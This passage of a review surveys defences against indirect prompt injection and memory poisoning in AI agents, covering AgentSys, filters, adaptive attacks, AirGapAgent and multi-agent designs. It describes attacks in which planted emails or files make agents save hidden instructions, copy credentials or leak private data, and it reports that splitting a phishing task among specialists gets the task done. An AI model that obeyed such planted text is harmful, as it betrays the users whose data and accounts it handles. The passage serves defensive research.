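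| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.49 → 72.68 | 36.90 → 4.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.15 → 26.40 | 14.11 → 3.45 |

AgentSys reduced successful attacks on all six models but lowered benign utility on four. With GPT-5.1, the newest, utility fell by almost 10 points, even though attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time without AgentSys. That loss seems hard to justify if the standard attack is the main danger, but a low success rate against standard attacks may understate how much a model needs isolation, as CAISI's tailored attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

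Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys against adaptive attacks on only one model, GPT-4o-mini. One attack they wrote, which tries to make a worker add a field of the attacker's choosing, raised the success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. They also used PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites failed attacks. PAIR raised the rate to 2.06% overall and to 6.94% (10 of 144 attacks) in the bank setting.

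These are small increases, but a more persistent attacker might find a better method. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let through 28.0% of attacks optimised by another model. *AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeeded much more often when users let a document decide what the agent should do, for instance by asking it to do whatever a file says. For such a request, AgentSys's main agent has to ask the worker for the file's instructions, and a planted instruction would fit the declared field as well as a genuine one.

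### Poisoned long-term memory

AgentSys discards each worker's context after use, but the returned values stay in the main agent's context for the rest of the task. Greshake and colleagues showed that an assistant with long-term memory can also save an attacker's text and use it in later conversations. Later studies measured how often such attacks succeed.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email that makes the assistant save a hidden instruction. The assistant then works normally until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as her income or health. At that point, the saved instruction makes it email her message to the attacker. An automated search adapted the attacker's email to each type of memory.

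After 100 harmless conversations, the attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% of the time with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. Many defences check tool outputs for instructions, but these assistants insert memories into the system prompt, so models tend to trust the saved instruction more than they would have in the original email.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted text in documents to make assistants save false facts about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a wish to have exported files uploaded to an outside address. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. False memories about how to carry out tasks were harder to plant, and Claude saved only 6.5% of those.

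A saved memory causes harm only if the assistant retrieves it and relies on it. A separate memory manager retrieved 90% to 98% of the false memories in conversations on a related subject and 3% to 18% in conversations on unrelated subjects. In the related conversations, the retrieved memories influenced the assistant 42% to 89% of the time. With this memory manager, the complete attack influenced 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks in which the assistant had to act.

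The researchers also tried some of their attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked, so this confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't show how common it is.

### Clearing and labelling memory

Das and colleagues compared several ways of limiting what the assistant remembers. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable memory of past conversations. The middle column is an average over seven kinds of task, some of which require memory.

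| What the assistant remembers | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99 | 85 |
| Nothing | 18 | 5 |
| Only the user's messages | 89 | 5 |
| Nothing from conversations in which it read email | 71 | 5 |
| Entries of at most 80 characters | 89 | 30 |
| Everything, with untrusted entries labelled | 71 | 0 |

Giving the assistant no memory, the closest equivalent to clearing it after every conversation, stopped nearly all attacks but made the assistant much less useful. The remaining 5% may have succeeded because the planted email was still in the inbox, where the assistant could read it again.

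Saving only the user's messages lowered the assistant's average score much less. But the assistant then remembered few of its own suggestions, and its score on tasks that required them fell from 95% to 25%. A user who asked it to continue with last week's plan would probably have to paste the plan in again. If the assistant saved nothing from conversations where it had read email, it could not later recall a contact's details from a message.

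Limiting the length of entries was less effective because an attacker can write a short instruction. When the assistant kept its memories as a simple list, the 80-character limit did not help Gemini, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time. A length limit on AgentSys's string fields might have the same weakness.

Once the assistant has read the inbox, the software labels everything saved afterward as untrusted. If the assistant later retrieves one of these entries, the software stops it from sending anything for the rest of that conversation. The attack needs both the saved instruction and an outgoing message, so it fails however persuasive the instruction is. The same rule stops the assistant from replying to an email it has just read unless the user steps in, and replying to email is a large part of its job.

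Clearing memory can also remove correct information that helps the assistant resist an attack. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested attacks meant to make an assistant use the wrong patient's record. When the researchers cleared a Llama model's memory between attacks, it accepted every poisoned entry and used the wrong patient number 53% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini started with relevant and correct records, only 25% of the poisoned entries got into its memory.

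Labels are less reliable when the model itself has to follow them. Pulipaka and colleagues marked external text as untrusted and told each model not to save memories from it. GPT-5.5 then saved 4.6% of the false preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8%. GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6%, and 84.0% when the researchers adapted the attack to the markings.

Labels enforced by software can also fail if they do not stay with the text as it moves. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a coding assistant that receives a false claim that a project has moved to a different database. The assistant gave the claim little weight when it came directly from the web, and the attack never succeeded. But the attack always succeeded when the claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's label. Tracing the claim back to the web reduced the success rate to zero again. However, the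 assistant also rejected a true correction from a source with a low trust rating, and so gave a wrong answer where an assistant without this protection gave the right one.

More precise labels may reduce this drawback. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) labels individual sentences, so one untrusted sentence does not make a whole memory unusable. On the MPBench benchmark, it lowered the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Both models also recalled more of the correct information than without the defence.

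## Filters and trained resistance, tested by adaptive attackers

Before a tool returns anything, CaMeL and AgentSys have already set what the main agent may read. A filter examines the output, removes whatever looks like a planted instruction and passes on the rest. The AgentSys sanitizer does this, but only after the validator has rejected a tool call. A filter that checks every output needs no declared fields or security policies, so developers can easily add one to an existing agent. But it works only if it recognises the attack, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets through.

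### The Minimizer and the Sanitizer

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a language model on each side of an agent's tools. The Minimizer checks what the agent is about to send to a tool and deletes anything the user's task does not require. If a planted instruction on a restaurant's website makes the agent add the user's home address to a booking, the Minimizer receives the user's request, the booking tool's description and the booking details, and should delete the address. The agent has already read the planted instruction by then, so the Minimizer limits only what outsiders receive.

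The Sanitizer restricts the agent's context. It receives each tool output along with the user's request and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injection. The agent reads only the rewritten version.

The table gives the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in percent. The researchers could not fully reproduce CaMeL, so they used its published figures.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
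|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02 | 50.01 | 57.69 |
| Minimizer | 70.01 | 50.03 | 18.15 |
| Sanitizer | 74.09 | 69.15 | 0 |
| Both | 58.41 | 58.59 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 53.60 | 54.50 | 0 |

The Minimizer mainly stopped attacks that steal data. It also deleted details that the tools needed, so adding it to the Sanitizer lowered benign utility by almost 16 points without preventing any more attacks.

The agent scored about 9 points lower with the Sanitizer alone. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks on which the agent did worse in at least two of three runs. They attributed the worse results to the agent's mistakes on seven tasks and to text the Sanitizer had removed on two. The Sanitizer also halved the number of input tokens, but it raised output tokens to 2.67 times the original number because a model has to rewrite every tool output.

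No attacks succeeded against the defence on AgentDojo or on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers added attacks. On InjecAgent, 0.3% of the simpler attacks still succeeded, and on Agent Security Bench 16.33% did, down from 68.75%. The researchers describe the defence as perfectly secure on all four benchmarks, and attribute the 16.33% to Agent Security Bench counting some harmless tool calls as successful attacks.

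### Tool result parsing

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that tools usually return more than the agent needs. To send an email, for example, an agent needs only one address, but the contacts tool may also return a phone number, a description and comments, any of which could contain an injection.

In their design, the agent first chooses a tool. A model then specifies what data it needs from the expected result, what format the data should have, and what values would make sense. For example, an age should be a number between 0 and 120. When the tool returns its output, the model extracts only data that fits these specifications. This module, ParseData, is similar to the declared fields in AgentSys, but it relies on a model to apply the format and limits.

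ParseData does not help much when the agent needs a long text, such as an email it has to summarise. A second module, CheckTool, shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If so, CheckTool gives the model the text again, along with the name of that tool, and instructs it to delete the passages that prompted the call.

The next table shows the effect of running ParseData and then CheckTool against AgentDojo's "important messages" attack. Each cell gives the percentage without the defence, then with it.

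| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.86 → 48.45 | 26.45 → 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.48 → 28.87 | 22.23 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.51 → 45.36 | 29.82 → 0.11 |

The defence stopped nearly every attack, but the Qwen agent completed only slightly more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defence. CheckTool caused much of this loss because it misclassified ordinary text as a trigger and deleted it. Qwen completed 63.92% of its tasks with ParseData alone, and 72.16% when ParseData could also read the whole conversation. The additional context made the other two models less accurate.

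Qwen completed slightly more tasks under attack (47.42%) than without one. Yu and colleagues suggest that the defence causes mistakes when there is nothing to remove, but that its benefits outweigh those mistakes during an attack. The way AgentDojo averages its results may also contribute. Office tasks make up 40 of the 97 ordinary tasks but 560 of the 949 attack pairs, so an agent that is good at office work will score better under attack.

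Yu and colleagues used only three fixed attacks. They acknowledge that their design, like AgentSys, does not stop an attacker who only replaces a value, such as a payment address.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

A Sanitizer with one general prompt stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks were too easy, since many use fixed phrases or special tags that a model can spot. In InjecAgent, the "enhanced" attacks worked less often than the basic ones on an unprotected GPT-4o (3.8% compared with 8.3%), probably because they look obviously malicious.

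They also found errors in how the benchmarks score agents. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces text that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent cannot pay the bill even if it ignores the injection. In another task, the agent must send someone a summary of an article, but it fails if it also sends that person any other message. After the researchers corrected such cases, the share of tasks that an unprotected GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. Other studies that used the original version probably underestimated how well agents work under attack.

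Agent Security Bench had a more serious flaw. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent chose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. An agent could also get a full utility score just by calling every available tool, as one Llama model did.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer harder in AgentDojo's Slack setting with three stages of attack, moving to the next only when the last had failed. They started with the standard attacks, then tried injections disguised as routine information, and finally used a model, given information about the defence, to revise each attack over ten rounds. None of the standard attacks succeeded, but the disguised ones succeeded in 12.5% of cases and the adaptive ones in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%.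 PromptArmor, a defence that uses a model to find and delete injections, let through 75.5%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the Sanitizer comparatively robust, and it did much better than PromptArmor. But a filter that lets through three attacks in ten cannot protect a mailbox on its own, and a determined attacker could go well beyond the ten rounds of revision tested.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

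The largest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They did not limit how much computing power the attacks could use, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all.

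The researchers used four kinds of attacker. A gradient-based attacker uses the target model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change, so it needs full access to the model. They found this method unreliable and used it against only one defence. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained with rewards for successful attacks. A search-based attacker uses a model to generate many variations of an attack, scores them and develops the best ones. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

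The table gives the results of the automated attacks in percent. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content from the model. The rest are defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95 |
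| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96–98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a classifier to block suspicious text | over 90 |
| PIGuard | Uses a classifier to block suspicious text | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | over 80 |
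| MELON | Compares tool calls with those in a second run without the user's request | 76–95 |

Attacks succeeded far less often in earlier tests. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. MELON let through less than 1% of attacks in the AgentSys comparison. Its higher figure here, 95%, is for an attacker who knows exactly how MELON works.

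The human attackers collectively beat every challenge they received, including a selected subset on which the search-based attacker succeeded in 69% of cases. One person working alone would presumably do worse than hundreds of competitors, but a company has to expect attackers to share what works.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different tasks, so these percentages cannot be used to rank them. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, while the Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. Some attackers also had more information than an outsider would. The search-based attacker received each classifier's confidence score, whereas someone who emails a Copilot user cannot see how Microsoft's classifier scored the message.

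However, another research group found the same broad result. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with a success rate above 50% against each.

None of the twelve defences isolates the planner from untrusted text. The four classifiers restrict what the agent reads only when they detect an attack, and if they miss one, the agent receives the complete text. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on detection to decide what an agent may read. They provide much less evidence about CaMeL or FIDES, in which software hides text because of its source, however harmless it looks. An attacker would have to influence either system through the reader's answers or find text that the software wrongly trusts, and Nasr and colleagues tested neither approach.

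They still see some value in classifiers, which block crude attacks and are easy to install. Google's scan of the public web found mostly crude attacks, so a classifier might stop many of the attacks an ordinary user encounters today. Making the classifier stricter also blocks more harmless text, because many successful injections look like routine office notices.

### Rewriting, delimiters and guard models in INFUSE

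In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several of these approaches on agents that work through the command line. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and 56 attacks, with injections planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and command output. In one test, GPT-4o-mini had to remove insecure cryptography from a project. The output of its first command included a false notice that it had to complete an access review before starting. The agent read the user's cloud credentials, copied them into a project file and then returned to the task.

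The researchers tested the defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which undefended agents were especially vulnerable. The table gives the average attack success rate for five models, most of them small.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Llama Guard, blocking suspicious text | 44.0 |
| Qwen Guard, blocking suspicious text | 43.8 |
| Rewriting text as neutral information | 41.9 |
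| Delimiters that mark the source of each text | 25.7 |
| Repeated warnings to follow only the user's request | 14.3 |

The defences that remove text from the context did worse than those that leave it in and warn the agent. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are chat moderation classifiers, and an instruction to complete an access review is hardly like the abusive messages they usually flag. Rewriting even slightly increased the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B.

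This rewriting did much worse than the Sanitizer did on AgentDojo. The benchmarks and models differ, and so do the designs. The Sanitizer receives the user's request, so it can remove instructions unrelated to the task. The INFUSE rewriter receives only the text and must preserve all code and file paths exactly. An injection in a code comment could therefore survive, and removing commands could miss an injection phrased as a fact, such as a statement that a review is mandatory.

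Warnings and delimiters also affected ordinary work unevenly. With warnings, task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. Nguyen and colleagues did not run every defence on the same tasks for every model, so small differences mean little. They also averaged results across all the places where injections appeared, which could hide that a defence works for files but fails for command output.

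Their attacks were also fixed rather than adapted to each defense, which matters most for the defenses that seemed to work best. Delimiters and warnings belong to the same family as Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which Nasr and colleagues broke more than 95% of the time. An attacker who knew about the repeated warning would write an injection to get around it.

INFUSE also includes a defence modelled on CaMeL, but it barely changed the attack success rate, which fell from 46.5% to 43.0% for GPT-4o-mini. This version only checks the commands an agent tries to run, and the agent still reads everything, so the result is not evidence against isolating the planner. The scoring also disadvantages such a defence, because a model acting as judge counts an agent as compromised once it adopts the attacker's goal, even if the defence then blocks the command.

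The attack success rates in INFUSE depend heavily on the software around the model. The researchers repeated 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded with their simple test agent, this time using the same models in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 102, or 22%, succeeded again.

### Models trained to resist injection

A developer can instead let the model read everything and train it to ignore planted instructions. StruQ, for example, trains a model on prompts that mark the instruction and the data as separate sections. The data sections contain injections, and the model learns to follow the original instruction anyway.

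This approach avoids most of the losses that come with restriction. The agent can read a supplier's full email, compare it with internal documents and use both to choose its next step, without needing a second model to copy or summarise anything. In the AgentSys tests, GPT-5.1 already resisted most standard attacks without isolation, and it completed more ordinary tasks than it did with isolation.

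Only someone with access to a model's weights can train it to resist injection, and they have to repeat the training for each new base model. Training also doesn't guarantee resistance. How well it protected Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained this way, depended heavily on the attacker. On INFUSE's fixed attacks, the training lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The search-based attacker of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time.

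The best recent figures for leading models under human attack come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering ordinary tool use, programming and computer use. The competition was not wholly independent, because several developers of the tested models sponsored it and contributed authors to the paper, as did the UK's AI Security Institute.

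In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final answer. In one, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker has planted a message with instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Restricting the agent's tools would hardly help, because the user asked it to manage email.

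Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged about 3.2% over all attempts. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 5% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5 and a 59% chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a hundred attempts, the chances would be about 39% and over 99%. These estimates are rough because the participants varied greatly in skill and the scenarios in difficulty. An attacker could also reuse a text that had worked before. Some attack strategies in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

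Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants, unlike a stranger sending an email, could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But the scoring lowered the rates. An attack that did its damage usually counted as a failure if it left a trace in the agent's answer, even though the user might notice only after the money was gone.

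Newer models do not always resist attacks better. In INFUSE, without added defences, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a requirement of the job and carried it out along with the user's request. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack, so a user who checked only the finished work would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

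## AirGapAgent and specialist agents: giving a model only what its subtask needs

Filters and training make a model harder to hijack, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. A designer can also withhold the user's private data, one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, so that a hijacked model has little to reveal.

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) built *AirGapAgent*, an early system of this kind, at Google. Developers also divide work among specialist agents, each of which receives only the instruction for its own step. This withholds the purpose of the work as well as the data, so an agent may help with something it would otherwise refuse.

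### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a table for dinner. The assistant has stored facts about her, including her name, phone number, allergies, medications and social security number. While it exchanges messages with the restaurant, an ordinary assistant has all of these facts in its context, along with an instruction to share only what the booking requires.

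Bagdasarian and colleagues attacked such an assistant with a method they call context hijacking, in which the attacker invents circumstances that would justify sharing a private fact. In one example, the restaurant's message claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age. The researchers compare the method to phishing. Training a model to resist it is hard because few facts are always secret. For example, it is appropriate to tell a doctor's office about her medications, but not a restaurant.

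AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first, the minimizer, receives the user's request and her data but nothing from the restaurant. It decides whether the booking requires each field, gives a reason, and then copies the permitted data, such as her name, phone number and allergies. The second model receives only this selection and talks to the restaurant. The story about aliens may still convince the second model, but it can't reveal her age because it never received it. The restaurant's messages never reach the minimizer, so an attacker can't enlarge the selection, however many messages they send.

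Unlike CaMeL's planner, the second model reads the outsider's text directly. The restaurant could still persuade it to accept a different time or a large deposit, if the model is allowed to agree to such terms. AirGapAgent protects only the data that the minimizer withholds from that model.

Sometimes the other party has a good reason to ask for more information, as when a doctor needs to know about a patient's habits. The system can then ask the user, who may approve sharing that one field. An attacker can try to make an unnecessary question sound routine, but he has to persuade the user, who knows what she asked the system to do.

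### Results under attack

The researchers generated 20 fictional user profiles with 26 fields each and wrote eight tasks, such as booking a table, preparing for a doctor's appointment and asking for film suggestions. They used Google's Gemini Ultra to label which fields each task justified sharing, then checked the labels. The table gives results for an easier subset of 20 fields and six tasks, with multiple-choice questions. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of private facts the assistant protected, and the last two show the percentage of permitted questions it answered correctly.

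| Model and design | Protected, no attack | Protected, attack | Answered, no attack | Answered, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, ordinary | 94.4 | 45.2 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 97.2 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Gemini Pro, ordinary | 95.7 | 37.6 | 74.1 | 98.7 |
| Gemini Pro, AirGapAgent | 97.6 | 92.0 | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 93.8 | 31.4 | 79.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 97.0 | 86.8 | 78.9 | 88.9 |
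| Mistral Large, ordinary | 88.9 | 34.8 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Mistral Large, AirGapAgent | 95.7 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 89.6 |

A single hijacking message made the ordinary assistants reveal more than half of the private facts. With AirGapAgent, they revealed between 3% and 13%. These leaks come from the minimizer's mistakes, because the second model can reveal only the private facts that the minimizer wrongly passed to it. Gemini Ultra may have done best partly because it also produced the labels used to identify mistakes.

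Without an attack, AirGapAgent lowered the share of permitted questions answered by 10 percentage points with Gemini Ultra and by less than 1 point with GPT-4. This loss may shrink as models improve. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more user data could be removed from ordinary prompts with stronger models than with weaker ones.

Across all 26 fields and eight tasks, AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra protected 93.2% of private facts under attack, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary assistant. When the assistant had to write its own answers instead of choosing from a list, AirGapAgent scored 84.2%. That figure probably understates the protection, because the scoring counted anything except a refusal as a failure. The score for whether the user had a pet was only 30%, even though the minimizer always left that field out, so the assistant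 must have guessed or made something up.

Withholding a field does little good if its value can be guessed from the permitted fields. For example, an email address often contains the user's name, which may suggest her gender or ethnicity.

The profiles were also tidier than most people's data. Each fact had its own labelled field that software could leave out, whereas a mailbox has no "medications" field. Each test consisted of one question and one answer.

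### Private details mixed into ordinary text

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on less orderly material. Its 246 tasks used working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and the programming site GitLab. The agent received a chat, email or set of notes that mixed relevant details with private, irrelevant ones. For example, a user might ask it to comment on a colleague's code, using a conversation that also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence. There was no attacker, so any leak was the agent's own mistake.

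They tried three remedies with GPT-4o. The first had a model remove unnecessary data before the agent started, much as AirGapAgent's minimizer does. The second checked the agent's output. The third left everything in the context but added privacy instructions and worked examples to the agent's prompt. The table gives the results for agents that read pages as text.

| Remedy | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks without a leak (%) |
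|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 64.6 |
| Filter before the task | 39.0 | 84.1 |
| Filter on the output | 37.4 | 84.6 |
| Privacy instructions and examples | 39.8 | 91.9 |

Here the instructions prevented more leaks than filtering out the data did, at about the same cost. The filter missed the most on Reddit tasks, where the agent writes long posts. It let through 26 leaks in 114 tasks, compared with 9 for the instructions.

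But this result is weak evidence of what happens under attack. The ordinary assistant in the AirGapAgent tests also had instructions to protect private data, and it followed them well until an outsider gave it a reason to share the data. If a filter removes 80% of the private details, even a hijacked agent can't leak those, whereas instructions leave all the details in the context.

A filter depends on a model's ability to judge what is private. Zharmagambetov and colleagues report that models seem much more careful when asked whether a detail is acceptable to share than when they carry out a task. However, the agent scores in that comparison are identical to the agents' task completion rates, which looks like an error. With the privacy scores from the paper's main results, GPT-4o still scores much higher when asked (91.5%) than when acting (63.8%), but both Llama models score higher when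 acting.

### Withheld data that the agent can still reach

A user can also limit what an agent reads by giving it a short summary instead of her files. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the agent can still reach the files. For example, a user who wants to return a product might give the agent the item, the purchase date and her reason. The shop's form also has a field for an order number. To fill it in, the agent opens her logged-in account and searches the order history and payment pages, which brings their contents into its context. The form then describes further details, such as a household member's contact information, as helpful for processing the return, and the agent fills them in.

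The form contains no instruction to open the account or abandon the task, so a filter for planted commands would remove nothing.

The researchers tested this on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms, using three agent frameworks and models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In completed tasks, the average disclosure score was 36.2% for the user's own data and 38.6% for other people's. These scores measure how much of the sensitive material the agent submitted, not how often it leaked something. The score for the user's own data also reflects how sensitive the material was.

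Agents did not always look for the missing detail. On the job application, three models made up an email address in every run, which protected the user's data but failed the task. Completing the summary usually reduced disclosure, though on travel bookings several models disclosed more once they had everything they needed. Cheong and colleagues think the models were then more easily swayed by the form's suggestions.

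Telling the agent which sources it could use raised the share of tasks completed without unauthorised disclosure from 10.3% to 23.3%, but lowered the overall completion rate to 29.8%, from either 41.1% or 52.8% (the paper gives both figures). Even with this instruction, agents often opened the forbidden sources but left their contents out of the form.

A check just before submission worked better. A separate model compared the form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field that contained anything not in the summary. In a test with three models, this reduced the disclosure scores from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people, without reducing the number of completed tasks. The check could not clear required fields, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put extra details in those. Like the Minimizer of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the check limits what the agent sends out.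 The agent has still read the private pages and could leak them another way.

Cheong and colleagues include AirGapAgent among the designs that leave sensitive sources reachable, but in its published tests the second model could not go back to the user's data. The criticism would apply if a company copied the design but gave the second model a browser logged in to the user's accounts. The software has to block that access, because telling the model not to use it is too weak a safeguard. *Minim* (2026) proposes a filter that runs on a trusted local system and scores each element of a web page for how sensitive it is and how necessary it is to the task, before the agent sees the page.

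### Specialists that see one step of a harmful task

AirGapAgent gives the second model the user's goal but withholds most of her data. A specialist agent may receive neither the goal nor the data. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects the handling of requests from a malicious user, but did not test indirect injection.

In one task, the user asks for an email that impersonates a vendor to get confidential project details from a manager. A single GPT-4o agent refuses. In the divided system, an orchestrator receives the same request and sends short instructions to specialists. One fills in the email's address, subject and text, and another clicks the send button. Each specialist starts with a fresh context containing only its instruction, and none refuses.

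The researchers compared 13 arrangements. These included a single agent, an orchestrator with one executor or several specialists, a chain in which each agent passes its work to the next, and a mesh in which agents delegate to each other freely. Some versions let agents see their own earlier reasoning or every agent's history. None of the prompts contained safety instructions. The tests covered 100 harmful browser tasks, 44 harmful desktop tasks and 160 requests for malicious code, with ordinary tasks for comparison.

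This table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each system completed.

| Model | Single agent | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 38 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 40 | 37 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 42 | 35 |

Dividing the work among specialist agents made three of the models much more likely to complete a harmful task and had little effect on the others. GPT-4o also did slightly better on ordinary browser tasks with specialists, scoring 95% to 98%, compared with 93% without them, so a developer who tested only ordinary tasks would have seen an improvement.

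On code requests, a single GPT-4o agent completed 9.4% of harmful tasks, four specialists completed 17.5%, and a chain of four completed 42.5%. GPT-5.4 completed none with either one agent or specialists, and 1.2% with the chain. The desktop results were less clear. When four specialists replaced the single agent, GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 4.5% to 9.1%, a difference of two tasks, while GPT-5.4's fell from 11.4% to 6.8%.

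### How much the missing context explains

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase largely to specialists seeing isolated instructions. That is only part of the explanation, because the orchestrator sees the whole request and also refused less often. With four specialists, GPT-4o refused 45% of the harmful browser tasks during planning, compared with 75% for the single agent.

The orchestrator alone may account for more than half of the increase in completed tasks. The single agent let 25 tasks past the planning stage and completed 10 of them. At the same rate, a system that let 55 past would complete 22, and the actual figure was 31. This estimate is rough because the tasks that got past planning were not the same in both cases. The orchestrator may let more tasks through because its prompt instructs it to choose a specialist and write a specific instruction, which focuses it on the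 next click.

Specialists refused about 4% of the browser tasks that reached them, while specialists working on code refused about 43% of the time. An instruction to fill in an address looks the same whether the email is honest or fraudulent, but an instruction to write part of a malicious program may reveal the program's purpose. A specialist therefore seems most likely to help with a harmful task when its own part looks ordinary.

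The study doesn't settle this, because it never gives a specialist the same instruction with and without the original request. The closest test let all agents see the full history of actions and reasoning. This should have reduced harm if missing context were the main problem, but the harm rate for GPT-4o with four specialists rose from 31% to 33% on browser tasks and from 17.5% to 23.8% on code. Llama's rose from 35% to 45% on browser tasks. Perhaps a specialist treats the others' cooperation as a sign that the task is acceptable.

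In the mesh, where agents could see the overall goal, GPT-4o completed only 7% of the harmful browser tasks. But the mesh did worse than the orchestrator with four specialists on the desktop and code tasks. More context gives a model grounds to refuse, though the model may still comply.

### Withholding data but not the purpose

A designer can withhold a user's data from a model and still tell it what the task is for. For example, a restaurant assistant needs to be told that it is booking dinner, but not what medications the user takes.

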